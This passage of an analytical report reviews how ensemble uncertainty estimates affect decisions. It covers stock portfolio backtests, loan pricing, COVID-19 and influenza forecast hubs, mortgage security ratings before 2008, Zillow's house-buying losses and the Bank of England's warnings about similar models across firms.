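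Retraining a network 100 times from scratch would take a lot of computation, so they start from the network they have already trained and run only ten more passes over each simulated history. They also calculate the standard error with a formula, which works because networks and simpler statistical methods have the same error in large samples. Their main results use the larger of the two standard errors. Their theory excludes networks with far more parameters than observations, which some finance researchers have recently favored.

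The retrained networks are in effect an ensemble, although the forecast still comes from the original network. An ordinary deep ensemble would miss much of this uncertainty because its members all learn from the same history. If small companies did well in the training years by luck, every member would forecast high returns for them, and an analyst could not tell from the members' agreement that luck was involved.

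The resulting interval describes the expected return, not the actual return. A stock's forecast return of 0.8% for next month might have a margin of half a percentage point, while its actual return could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

### Investing only when the forecast exceeds its margin

Liao and colleagues assume an investor who prepares for the worst value in the interval. If the forecast return above the risk-free rate is $\hat\mu$ and its margin of error is $q$, the worst case for a buyer is $\hat\mu - q$. The worst case for someone who sells the stock short, betting on a fall, is $\hat\mu + q$. If the interval contains zero, both a purchase and a short sale have a worst case that loses money, so the investor holds nothing. Otherwise the best position is

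$$f = \pm\frac{|\hat\mu| - q}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

with the sign of the forecast, where $\sigma$ is the stock's volatility and $\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk. With $\gamma = 1$ and no margin, this is the Kelly position described earlier.

The margin depends on the confidence level the investor demands. Suppose two stocks have forecasts of 0.8% and 0.3%, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. The table gives the position as a share of what the investor would hold without a margin.

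| Confidence level | Margin | Forecast of 0.8% | Forecast of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 points | 76% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 49% | 0% |
| 75% | 0.69 points | 14% | 0% |

These cuts are much larger than ordinary risk calculations require. If the stock's monthly volatility is 10%, adding the squared standard error to the variance raises it from 100 to 100.36 and reduces the Kelly position by less than half a percent. Forecast errors matter more in a portfolio of hundreds of stocks, because the stocks share them while much of their separate noise cancels. Even so, Liao and colleagues assume an investor who dislikes uncertainty about the expected return in itself, beyond the risk it adds. The rule may also help an investor without that dislike, because a portfolio program puts the most money on the most extreme forecasts, which are more likely than others to be extreme by mistake.

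With many stocks, the problem is provably the same as ordinary portfolio selection with a penalty of $q_i|f_i|$ on each position. This penalty, which statisticians call the lasso, sets many positions to exactly zero.

They tested the rule on the 500 largest companies with at least 20 years of data. Both criteria are known at the time of investing, so this selection doesn't create survivorship bias, but it does limit the results to long-established firms. The last column of the table adds a comparison they don't make, the return from reducing every position in the ordinary portfolio by the same proportion until its volatility matches that of the cautious one.

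| Portfolio, 1983–2021 | Mean yearly return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall | Stocks with no position (median month) | Return of ordinary portfolio at same volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no margin | 30.4% | 26.3% | 1.15 | 68% | 0% | 30.4% |
| 25% confidence | 18.9% | 15.9% | 1.19 | 49% | 39% | 18.4% |
| 50% confidence | 10.7% | 8.7% | 1.24 | 27% | 71% | 10.0% |
| 75% confidence | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.11 | 11% | 90% | 4.9% |

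The most striking improvement is in maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, which dropped from 68% to 27% at the 50% level, mostly because the portfolio invested less. Cutting the ordinary portfolio to a third of its size, without any uncertainty estimate, would have reduced its maximum drawdown to roughly 30%. At equal volatility, the intervals added about 0.7 percentage points of return a year at the 50% level and subtracted 0.2 at the 75% level.

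A gain of 0.09 in the Sharpe ratio could easily be due to chance. Over 39 years, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.16. If the two portfolios' monthly returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is still about 0.08. The results for larger groups of companies are more encouraging.

| Sharpe ratio | 500 largest | 750 largest | 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no margin | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
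| 25% confidence | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| 50% confidence | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| 75% confidence | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The two lower confidence levels beat the ordinary portfolio in all six comparisons, though the three groups overlap heavily, so these are not independent tests. The 75% level did worse every time. At that level the investor holds so few stocks that single events strongly affect the results. With the 750 largest companies, one month with a gain of 39% accounts for over 40% of the portfolio's variance over 39 years. The Sharpe ratio counts that gain as risk, which partly explains the poor score. An investor in 1983 would also not have known which confidence level would work best.

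### Buying only stocks with reliable forecasts

Most mutual funds don't sell short, so Liao and colleagues also tested a simpler use of the intervals. Each month, a fund buys equal amounts of the stocks with the highest forecasts. The cautious version considers only stocks whose expected return is significantly above zero. Testing thousands of stocks at once would let many pass by luck, so the researchers adjust the cutoff to limit the expected share of false discoveries among those that pass.

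| Companies considered | Stocks bought | Highest forecasts: return, Sharpe ratio | Significant forecasts only: return, Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 67.0%, 1.37 | 67.3%, 1.51 |
| All | 500 | 38.5%, 1.17 | 44.1%, 1.40 |
| Without the smallest quarter | 100 | 26.9%, 0.81 | 29.2%, 1.09 |
| Without the smallest quarter | 500 | 20.8%, 0.93 | 25.2%, 1.10 |

The cautious version did better in every row and, unlike the previous rule, raised the average return, so it is the stronger evidence that the intervals contain useful information. The researchers warn against trusting the absolute figures. No fund could have earned 67% a year above the risk-free rate for 39 years, and more than half of that return disappears when the smallest companies are excluded. A fund's costs would probably also differ between the two versions, depending on how often stocks enter and leave the list.

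Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Adjusted Sorting for Asset Pricing with Machine Learning*, change the ranking instead of excluding stocks. They sort stocks by a bound of each forecast's interval, not by the forecast itself. Two stocks with the same forecast of 1% therefore rank differently if their margins are 0.2 and 0.9 points. This improved US stock portfolios built with a wide range of machine-learning models, mainly by reducing volatility, and helped flexible models most. The gains depended on each stock's own uncertainty, and measures of overall monthly uncertainty did not explain them.

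The improvement persisted even when Liu and colleagues built the bounds from incomplete or wrongly specified uncertainty estimates. This fits the earlier observation that a fund choosing stocks from a ranked list needs the right order but not accurate probabilities. It also weakens the case for careful uncertainty estimates in this kind of strategy. If rough estimates work nearly as well, the gain may come from something they share with careful ones, such as steering the fund away from volatile stocks.

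### Disagreement as a forecast of returns

The spread of an ensemble's forecasts might also predict returns directly. In *Machine Forecast Disagreement*, Bali and colleagues treat 100 forecasting models as 100 investors who see the same data and interpret it differently. They measure disagreement about a stock by the spread of the models' forecasts, and find that stocks with a large spread tend to earn lower returns afterwards.

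They explain this as mispricing. Suppose two shares are each worth 100, and investors' estimates run from 98 to 102 for one and from 90 to 110 for the other. Pessimists could push the prices down by selling short, but short selling is costly and many funds don't do it. If the more optimistic half of investors sets the prices, the shares might trade at 101 and 105, and the buyers lose about 1% and 5% when the prices fall to 100.

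The rival explanation is that more uncertainty can make an indebted company's shares less risky. Such shares resemble an option on the company's assets, because shareholders keep the gains but do not bear the worst losses. More uncertainty about the assets makes the option more valuable and less sensitive to the market. Investors therefore require a lower return on the shares, although they usually demand a higher one for bearing more uncertainty.

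An investor's response depends on which explanation is right. If disagreement marks overpriced shares, selling them short is profitable before costs, but the profit exists because short selling is expensive. If the low return reflects low risk, an investor gains nothing by trading on it. Either way, a fund that can't sell short would have avoided poor returns by skipping stocks with high disagreement. This complicates the interpretation of all the backtests above, because a strategy that avoids uncertain stocks may succeed by making fewer forecasting mistakes or because those stocks have low returns, and its Sharpe ratio can't show which.

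### When the most uncertain positions are the best ones

Cutting uncertain positions can also remove the best ones. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) describes a strategy that uses boosted trees to rank up to 100 US-listed shares linked to AI. Each month it buys the ten highest-ranked and shorts the ten lowest-ranked. The backtest covers February 2016 to February 2025.

Boosted trees don't provide a usable spread, so Sanderink trains another model to predict how wrong each ranking will be. If the trees place a share at the 90th percentile and its return lands at the 40th, the error is 0.50. The uncertainty score is the predicted error minus an estimate of unavoidable noise. On average, shares with higher scores have larger errors. In the final test period, from January 2024, the fifth of shares with the lowest scores had an average error of 0.25, and the fifth with the highest had 0.43.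 But for individual shares, the correlation between the score and the error was only about 0.19.

The uncertainty score also tended to be higher for shares with stronger signals, with a median correlation of 0.62. This is largely because errors can be larger at the ends of a ranking. A share ranked at the 95th percentile can miss by up to 95 points, while one ranked in the middle can miss by at most 50. Even if the rankings had no predictive value, the average error would be 45 points at the 95th percentile and 25 in the middle. A fund that shrinks its positions as uncertainty rises therefore reduces them most at the top and bottom of the ranking, where the strategy earns its return.

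Liao and colleagues' rule largely avoids this problem because it compares the margin with the forecast. Suppose one stock has a forecast of 3% with a margin of 1.5 points, and another has a forecast of 0.5% with a margin of 0.6 points. Under their rule, the investor buys the first and skips the second. If the investor instead sized each holding in inverse proportion to its margin, the second stock would get two and a half times as much money as the first.

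Sanderink recommends cutting the most uncertain 15% of positions by 30% and leaving the rest unchanged. The evidence for this cap is hard to assess because the Sharpe ratios in the paper's abstract contradict those in its introduction. The table compares the two sets of ratios for the strategy with and without the cap.

| | Whole period: with cap | Without | Final period: with cap | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
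| Abstract | 1.877 | 1.886 | 0.925 | 0.375 |
| Introduction | 0.884 | 0.817 | 0.316 | 0.191 |

The cap slightly hurt performance over the whole period according to the abstract's figures, but helped according to the introduction's. The paper also tests sizing positions by uncertainty after removing the uncertainty's link to signal strength. The text reports a Sharpe ratio of −0.45 for this method in the final period, but a table gives 0.95, the best of any variant that sometimes stops trading. The clearest evidence of harm comes from a different ranking model, where sizing by uncertainty lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.62 to 0.43. The geometric argument is convincing, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

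The final period is too short to settle the matter. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a follow-up that retests the strategy, reports that the Sharpe ratios of 0.925 and 0.375 rest on five complete months. Over five months, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.5.

The choice of companies also favors the strategy. Sanderink included delisted shares where the data allowed, but the shares come from a fixed list of AI-related companies, only one of which left the US market during the nine years. Companies that failed, or that nobody associated with AI by the end, seem to be missing. An investor in 2016 could not have drawn up that list. Buying and shorting within the list offsets some of the bias, but probably not all.

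### Stopping altogether

Sanderink's strategy also holds the whole portfolio in cash when the model's recent rankings have poorly matched the returns that followed. This rule kept the strategy out of the market on 47% of days. The recent rankings had been better than chance on 80% of the days when it traded, compared with 66% of all days.

The strategy still had lower risk-adjusted returns with these controls. The follow-up paper reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.73 with no uncertainty controls and 1.88 with the switch, the cap and smaller positions in volatile shares. In the final period the ratios were 1.65 and 0.93, although these again cover only five months. The controls reduced the largest fall during the difficult spring and summer of 2024 only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

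A control can accurately detect that a model has become worse and still reduce the investor's return. In this backtest, about half the days the strategy sat out were good ones. The switch was also based on the quality of the ranking across all the shares, while the profit depended on the twenty at the extremes. In 2024 the average rank correlation between forecasts and returns fell from 0.072 to 0.010, yet the portfolio without controls kept making money, including a 64% return in one month.

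The switch relies on past results because the uncertainty scores gave little warning of bad rankings. Sanderink averaged the scores over all shares each day to test whether a high average predicted a day with bad rankings. The AUROC was 0.55 over the whole period, barely better than chance. The follow-up paper proves that no such average can work if the relation between the inputs and returns changes while the inputs look the same. Khan and Šiljak's robot experiment, described earlier, failed for the same reason.

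The remedy is to check outcomes sooner. The forecasts cover 20 trading days, but Sanderink found that comparing them with only the first five days of returns gave a useful alarm. It detected periods of failure with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for an alarm that used all 20 days. Of 21 breakdowns with no warning sign in the inputs, the five-day alarm caught 10 and the 20-day alarm caught 5.

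In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026), an investor without enough evidence for a forecast abstains by moving the money into a default portfolio that doesn't depend on forecasts, rather than by holding cash. The investor can also bet against the forecast if its direction has been consistently wrong. A limit set in advance caps the total loss relative to the default portfolio, even if the forecasts fail completely. For a fund whose clients expect it to stay invested, moving to a default portfolio is closer to referral in medicine than holding cash is, since someone or something else still makes the decision.

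### Better intervals with no better returns

Sanderink's work tests this report's question unusually directly, by measuring both the quality of the uncertainty estimates and the money they earn. Standard conformal intervals for the ranking error were meant to contain 90% of outcomes and did so overall, but they contained 98% for the least uncertain third of shares and only 78% for the most uncertain third. After Sanderink scaled the intervals by the uncertainty score, they contained 92% for the least uncertain third and 88% for the most uncertain. Recalibration also improved the health measure behind the switch, cutting its Brier score from 0.266 to 0.207.

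Neither improvement led to a measurable gain. Sanderink tried eight ways of using the better estimates to adjust positions, including scaling investments by the recalibrated probability of a good day. The best changed the Sharpe ratio by +0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to +0.23. The test had only 15 months of new data, so it can't exclude a moderate benefit or loss. But the result shows that accurate intervals alone aren't enough for an investor to decide how to trade, and that better calibration is not evidence of better returns.

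### How certain a Sharpe ratio is

All these comparisons depend on Sharpe ratios, which also have errors. The simple formula treats the portfolio's returns as the only source of uncertainty. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) shows that this formula can be badly wrong when the goal is to learn how valuable a set of predictors is. The portfolio's positions depend on a model's forecasts, and errors in those forecasts distort the result. Like Liao and colleagues, Barendse and Cheng find that data on thousands of stocks don't necessarily solve the problem, because the stocks share risks.

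Their correction removes most of the effect of small forecasting errors. A simple case shows how such a correction can work. Suppose an investor's position in a stock index equals the forecast return $\hat m$, the true expected return is $m$, and the actual return is $R$. With perfect forecasts the average profit would be $m^2$. The usual estimate averages $\hat m R$, which has an expected value of $\hat m m$. A forecast of 1.3% when the truth is 1% therefore overstates the profit by 30%. The corrected estimate averages

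$$2\hat m R - \hat m^2$$

which has an expected value of $m^2 - (\hat m - m)^2$. The same forecasting error now understates the profit by 9%. An error of 0.1 points would cause a mistake of 10% in the usual estimate and 1% in the corrected one. The correction also requires that the model did not learn its forecasts from the returns used to evaluate them.

Barendse and Cheng applied their method to a well-known set of stock predictors. The strongest strategies that bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted those with the lowest still beat the market by a statistically significant margin, but no strategy that moved in and out of the whole market did. The corrected Sharpe ratios were mostly close to the usual ones, but the confidence intervals often differed. Some were narrower, and others were much wider, especially for very flexible models.

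The method measures what the predictors would be worth to someone who knew the true expected returns. An investor who has to trade on an estimated model may earn less. The correction also doesn't account for other strategies the researcher tried and didn't report.

### Default probabilities and the price of a loan

Calibrated probabilities suit lending better than stock picking, because the price of a loan depends directly on the chance of default. Studies of credit models usually report how well the model ranks borrowers, sometimes along with a Brier score. Few seem to measure what a lender gained or lost by recalibrating an ensemble, so the likely effects have to be worked out from the arithmetic of a loan.

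Suppose a lender pays 4% a year for its money and loses 60% of the amount lent when a borrower defaults. If the probability of default is $p$, the interest rate that breaks even on a one-year loan is

$$r = \frac{0.04 + 0.6p}{1-p}$$

A borrower with a 5% risk of default should pay interest of 7.4%, and one with a 10% risk should pay 11.1%. If the model gives 5% to a borrower whose true risk is 10%, the lender charges 7.4% and loses 3.4 for every 100 lent. Every error in the estimated risk changes the interest rate, whereas many errors in a medical model don't change the treatment decision.

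Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in lending, because borrowers can go elsewhere. Suppose every applicant has a true risk of 5%, but the model gives half of them 2.5% and the other half 7.5%, so its average forecast is exactly right. The lender offers the first group 5.6% interest and the second 9.2%, while a competitor with a correct model offers everyone 7.4%. The first group accepts and the second leaves, so the lender loses 1.6 per 100 lent.

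A lender using an underconfident ensemble, such as a plain average of calibrated models, would overcharge its safest borrowers and lose them to competitors, while undercharging its riskiest borrowers and keeping them. Recalibrating the average would correct both errors.

If the lender charges everyone the same rate and only decides whom to accept, the treatment threshold returns. At a fixed rate of 12%, and with the other figures unchanged, a loan is worth making when the risk of default is below

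$$p^* = \frac{0.12-0.04}{0.12+0.6} = 11\%$$

A model that predicts a 3% default risk for a borrower whose true risk is 6% then does no harm. One that predicts 8% for a borrower whose true risk is 20% costs the lender an expected 6.4 per 100 lent. A bank that accepts the best 60% of applicants needs only the ranking to choose them, but it needs calibrated probabilities to know how much capital to hold against losses.

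Defaults are rare, so developers may duplicate the defaulted loans in the training data. If this has the same effect as in Andersen and colleagues' clinical tests, the predicted probabilities of default will be far too high. A lender that used them unadjusted would turn away good customers or overprice almost every loan.

Backtests of lending models have a problem that stock backtests largely avoid, because lenders learn the outcome only for the loans they granted, while market prices exist even for stocks a fund didn't buy. If a new model would accept applicants whom the old one rejected, the records contain no defaults or repayments for them. The new model can therefore look calibrated on past borrowers and still be wrong about these applicants.

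Borrowers, like stocks, also share risks. Suppose a lender has five years of records with 10,000 loans a year and a default rate of 3%. If the defaults were independent, the standard error of that rate would be 0.08 percentage points. But if recessions and interest rates make the rate vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is about 0.7 points, roughly nine times as large. Resampling individual borrowers would miss this extra uncertainty for the same reason that resampling individual stocks fails. Resampling whole years would give a more realistic estimate, but if none of the five years included a recession, the records can't show how the model would perform in one.

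## Forecasts in public and commercial use

Researchers can rerun a backtest with other settings without anyone losing money. A public agency that posts a forecast, or a company that buys houses based on one, has only one attempt. Such cases show what people did with a stated probability and what they lost as a result, but misstated uncertainty is seldom the only thing that went wrong.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

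The best-documented example is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, teams from universities, companies and government laboratories sent it forecasts of reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, which it combined into an ensemble. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on this ensemble.

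For each place and week, a team submitted a list of quantiles instead of a single number. A 97.5% quantile of 2,000 cases means the team gave a 97.5% chance to 2,000 cases or fewer. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. At first the Hub averaged the teams' values at each quantile level. In July 2020 it switched to their median, weighting every team equally, because software errors or faulty data sometimes led teams to submit extreme forecasts. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures showed a spike in deaths that a later revision spread over earlier weeks, and the teams' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude.

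Taking the median of each quantile can hide disagreement between teams. Suppose three teams are equally confident but give different 95% intervals of 900–1,100, 1,400–1,600 and 1,900–2,100 cases. The median of the lower ends is 1,400 and the median of the upper ends is 1,600, so the ensemble's interval is the same as the middle team's. Averaging the teams' probabilities would give an interval from about 930 to 2,070. Combining quantiles avoids the underconfidence that comes from averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasts, but it does little to correct overconfident ones.

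Giving more weight to better teams was difficult because some fell from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks. Ray and colleagues concluded that the plain median was a good choice in these conditions and that weights help when some teams have a stable record. The Hub adopted a weighted ensemble for its death forecasts in November 2021.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases by 24 teams over 73 weeks. They scored each forecast by adding up penalties over its quantiles. At the 97.5% quantile, each case by which the actual count exceeds the stated value is penalized 39 times as heavily as each case by which it falls short, so a team can't expect to improve its score by stating a range it doesn't believe. They compared the scores with those of a naive baseline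 that repeats the latest weekly count and attaches a range.

Only seven of 22 teams beat this baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. The Hub ensemble beat it at every geographic scale and matched or beat it in every state. But its intervals were too narrow, and most teams' intervals were worse. Some teams' 95% intervals contained the reported number as little as 23% of the time. No team's 50% interval contained it more than 36% of the time at any scale.

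The worst failures came when cases were rising fast. In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained less than half of the reported counts even one week ahead. Forecasters' intervals again covered less than half of the outcomes as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. A hospital that prepared for the upper end of a 95% interval would expect to fall short about one week in 40. When forecasters underestimate a rise, nearly all the outcomes outside the interval are above it, so if half the outcomes fell outside, the hospital would fall short almost every other week.

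These repeated failures led the CDC to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, as Omicron spread, reported case counts fell outside the 95% interval for most places at every horizon from one to four weeks.

The harm done by the narrow intervals is much harder to estimate. The forecasts appeared on government web pages and in official updates, and some people used them to judge their own risk. Nobody seems to have measured which decisions wider intervals would have changed. A hospital watching its own admissions rise may have ignored the forecast, and a hospital with no spare staff could not have acted on a better one.

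The ensemble did better than almost all of its members, so it was not the main problem. Only two teams had better interval coverage at the scales for which they submitted forecasts. One of them, LNQ-ens1, was also an ensemble, and it was the only team whose 95% intervals reached at least 90% coverage at every scale. Better average coverage was therefore possible with combined forecasts.

A more likely cause is that the combined models shared assumptions. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing and other behavior would change during the forecast period. The others could all be wrong in the same direction when people changed their habits. Still, the three didn't clearly do better as a group, since only one of them beat the baseline for both states and the country. None of the models could learn much about Omicron before it had spread.

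The evaluation also contains less evidence than its size suggests. About 97% of the 9.7 million forecasts were for counties, neighboring places had their waves at about the same time, and the whole period included only about four surges. This is enough to show that the intervals failed repeatedly, but not enough to estimate how wide they should have been in the next surge.

Recalibrating on past errors would have widened the intervals in quiet weeks too, unless the Hub could tell early that a surge was coming, which the forecasts had failed to do. The remaining choices were to publish much wider ranges or nothing. A range from half to four times the current number would have made clear to officials that they should not rely on the forecast, but it would have been little use for planning beds. The CDC stopped publishing the forecasts, much as a referral system withholds its prediction in a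 single uncertain case.

Forecasts of deaths were more reliable. Lopez and colleagues report that earlier evaluations had found the Hub's ensemble consistently accurate for deaths. One reason is that deaths follow cases by some weeks, so forecasters could partly anticipate them from recent cases. An individual team reached similar reliability without the Hub. In *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States*, the team's 95% intervals, apparently for deaths, contained 91% of outcomes one week ahead and 89% two weeks ahead.

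### Other forecasts of respiratory viruses

Forecasts were also overconfident outside the United States. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed 13 teams from October to December 2020 and found that intervals were generally too narrow, while the combined forecasts did relatively well. The evaluators fixed their methods before the first forecast, so they could not later choose a measure that made the results look better.

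Australia's ensemble also had trouble predicting when a wave would turn. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, it tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, but in the examples from early 2022 the actual peaks still fell inside its intervals. One forecast for Victoria had an extremely wide interval because the ensemble included a very uncertain model that week. The Hub's median would probably have discarded that model's contribution. The Australian rule kept it, so the forecast was less precise but better reflected the forecasters' uncertainty.

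The CDC's later influenza forecasts also had intervals that were too narrow, so a new disease wasn't the only reason for the problem. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports how often the ensemble's 95% intervals for hospital admissions contained the actual number.

| Season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
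| 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% |

In the second season, hospital admissions fell outside the combined forecast's 95% interval 22% of the time at four weeks ahead, more than four times the expected 5%. Almost all the individual models were overconfident too. While admissions were rising and peaking that season, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes, and that model used human judgment. But nobody had forecast laboratory-confirmed admissions on this scale before, so the teams had little past data to learn from.

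Researchers have since built models with better intervals, at least on past data. The model in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* produced intervals that contained close to the stated share of outcomes when its developers tested it on the Hub's COVID-19 records, though the widest intervals still contained slightly too few. The developers used only figures available on each forecast date, but unlike the Hub's teams, they designed their method knowing how the pandemic had gone.

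### Mortgage securities before 2008

The credit rating agencies' models for mortgage securities also combined many probabilities into one, but they were not machine-learning ensembles. An ensemble's members all predict the same outcome, whereas a rating model combines predictions about different loans. In both, the result depends on how strongly errors are correlated.

A mortgage security pools thousands of home loans. Investors buy claims on the borrowers' payments, ranked by priority in layers called tranches. Defaults hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one loses money only if a large share of borrowers default. How likely that is depends on how correlated the defaults are.

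The Gaussian copula, a standard model of such pools, gives each borrower a score made up of a shared part $Z$, such as house prices, and a private part $\varepsilon$, such as illness or divorce:

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two borrowers' scores. The borrower defaults when the score falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of default and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a very large pool the private parts average out, and the share of defaults $D$ depends only on $Z$. It exceeds a limit $x$ with probability

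$$P(D>x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(x)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Suppose the top tranche loses money when more than a fifth of the borrowers default. The table gives the chance of that for invented values of $p$ and $\rho$.

| Correlation | Each loan has a 5% risk | Each loan has a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 12% |

An agency that assumes a 5% risk and a correlation of 0.05 would consider the tranche almost free of risk. If it is wrong about only one of these numbers, the chance of loss is about 2%, and if it is wrong about both, 12%. So heavy losses among top-rated tranches don't prove that the correlation was the only error.

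The agencies then made matters worse by rating a second layer of securities, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO's creators bought low-rated tranches from many mortgage pools and divided the payments into tranches again. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that about 80% of these CDOs' tranches received the top rating, AAA.

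Suppose a CDO holds 100 low-rated tranches that each have a 2% chance of failing, and its own top tranche is safe unless more than 20 of them fail. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 20 fail is less than one in a trillion. But risks specific to individual loans average out in a large pool, so a tranche of that pool fails only when the conditions its loans share are bad enough. If every pool depends on the same national house prices, all 100 tranches fail together. The top tranche then also has a 2% chance of failing, so dividing the payments a second time has not made it any safer.

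Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated tranche of a collateralized debt obligation would default within five years. According to the agency's internal figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the estimated rate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

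However, a downgraded security does not necessarily default, and the top tranches of the original pools did much better than the CDOs. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA-rated securities backed directly by home loans without a government guarantee had lost an average of 2.3% of their value by the end of 2013. The wrong correlation assumption did the most damage where the agencies had applied it twice.

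The ratings also depended on factors outside the models. In 2012, John Griffin and Dragon Tang published a study of 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often approved larger AAA tranches than its main model supported. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Issuers paid the agencies for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to give high ratings.

Banks, funds and insurers relied on the ratings and held large amounts of AAA securities, often with borrowed money and little capital against losses. Accurate default probabilities would have made these positions look riskier and more expensive to hold, so misstated uncertainty probably explains a good part of the losses. It doesn't explain why lenders made so many bad loans, or why so many institutions financed long-term holdings with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks.

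### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business made owners cash offers, repaired the houses and tried to resell them within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its unsold houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and it forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

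The company's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed uncertainty, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He was in effect admitting that the company had been overconfident, but his statement doesn't show what ranges it had attached to its forecasts, or whether anyone used them to decide how many houses to buy.

Zillow published error rates for the Zestimate, its public estimate of a house's value. In 2021 the median error was about 2% for houses on the market and 7% for houses off the market. These rates apply to estimates of a house's present value, whereas a company that resells houses has to predict the price several months ahead.

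It is unclear whether the model was an ensemble. Zillow described the Zestimate it introduced in June 2021 as a neural network, but it doesn't seem to have published the full design of the system that set its offers and predicted resale prices. The case therefore isn't evidence against ensembles, but it illustrates two ways a forecast's errors can fail to cancel.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 houses worth $350,000 each, or $3.5 billion in total, and its estimate for each one is off by 7% in a random direction. These errors almost entirely cancel out in the total. But if the company also expects overall prices to be 5% higher at resale than they turn out to be, it loses $175 million, and buying more houses increases the loss. The average error per house does not measure this shared error.

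The other problem is that owners who know what their house is worth will accept an offer that is too high and reject one that is too low. If offers have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 7% and owners accept only the ones that are too high, the company overpays by an average of 5.6%, even though its estimates are right on average. The lender in the earlier example had the same problem, because it attracted the borrowers it had undercharged. The company can correct for this by offering less when its estimate is less certain, so a good uncertainty estimate for each house would be directly useful.

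The whole loss cannot be attributed to the forecasts. In October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year because it could not renovate and resell the houses fast enough. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that the company had raised its offers earlier in the year to buy more houses. If so, managers took larger positions than a cautious reading of the forecasts would have supported, and the company might have lost money even with a calibrated model.

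Opendoor, a larger company in the same business, kept buying houses in 2021 without a comparable write-down, which suggests that Zillow's losses were not inevitable. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, when the housing market turned. It may have had better forecasts than Zillow in 2021, or it may only have had its bad quarter later.

### Similar models across the financial system

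Zillow's mistake mainly hurt Zillow, but the Bank of England worries that many firms could make mistakes at the same time because their models are alike. Although nobody combines those models on purpose, market prices and the supply of credit reflect all the firms' decisions, so correlated errors matter much as they do in an ensemble.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes two ways that firms' reliance on shared models or data could harm the financial system. In lending, an undetected error in widely used open-source components or data could lead many firms to underestimate certain risks, then cut credit at the same time when the losses arrived. The Bank compares this with 2008, when collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble. In trading, shared models or data could lead firms to hold similar positions and sell them together in a crisis,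 which would push prices down further.

Good risk management at each firm would not necessarily prevent lenders from failing together. Suppose each of 100 lenders correctly estimates that it has a 1% chance a year of badly underestimating its losses. If their errors are independent, about one lender fails each year and the others take over its customers. If all 100 use the same model, no lender fails in most years, but in one year out of a hundred they all fail.

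Better uncertainty estimates could make a sell-off worse. Under the Kelly formula, an investor whose volatility estimate rises from 20% to 40% should cut the position to a quarter of its size. One fund can do this without moving the price, but if hundreds of funds use the same accurate volatility model, they all try to sell three-quarters of their holdings at once. Volatility then rises further, the model correctly raises its estimate, and the formula requires the funds to sell more.

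The Bank also lists reasons why AI might make markets safer. Better use of data could leave fewer funds exposed to a sudden price move, and more personalized investment advice could make investors' holdings less alike.

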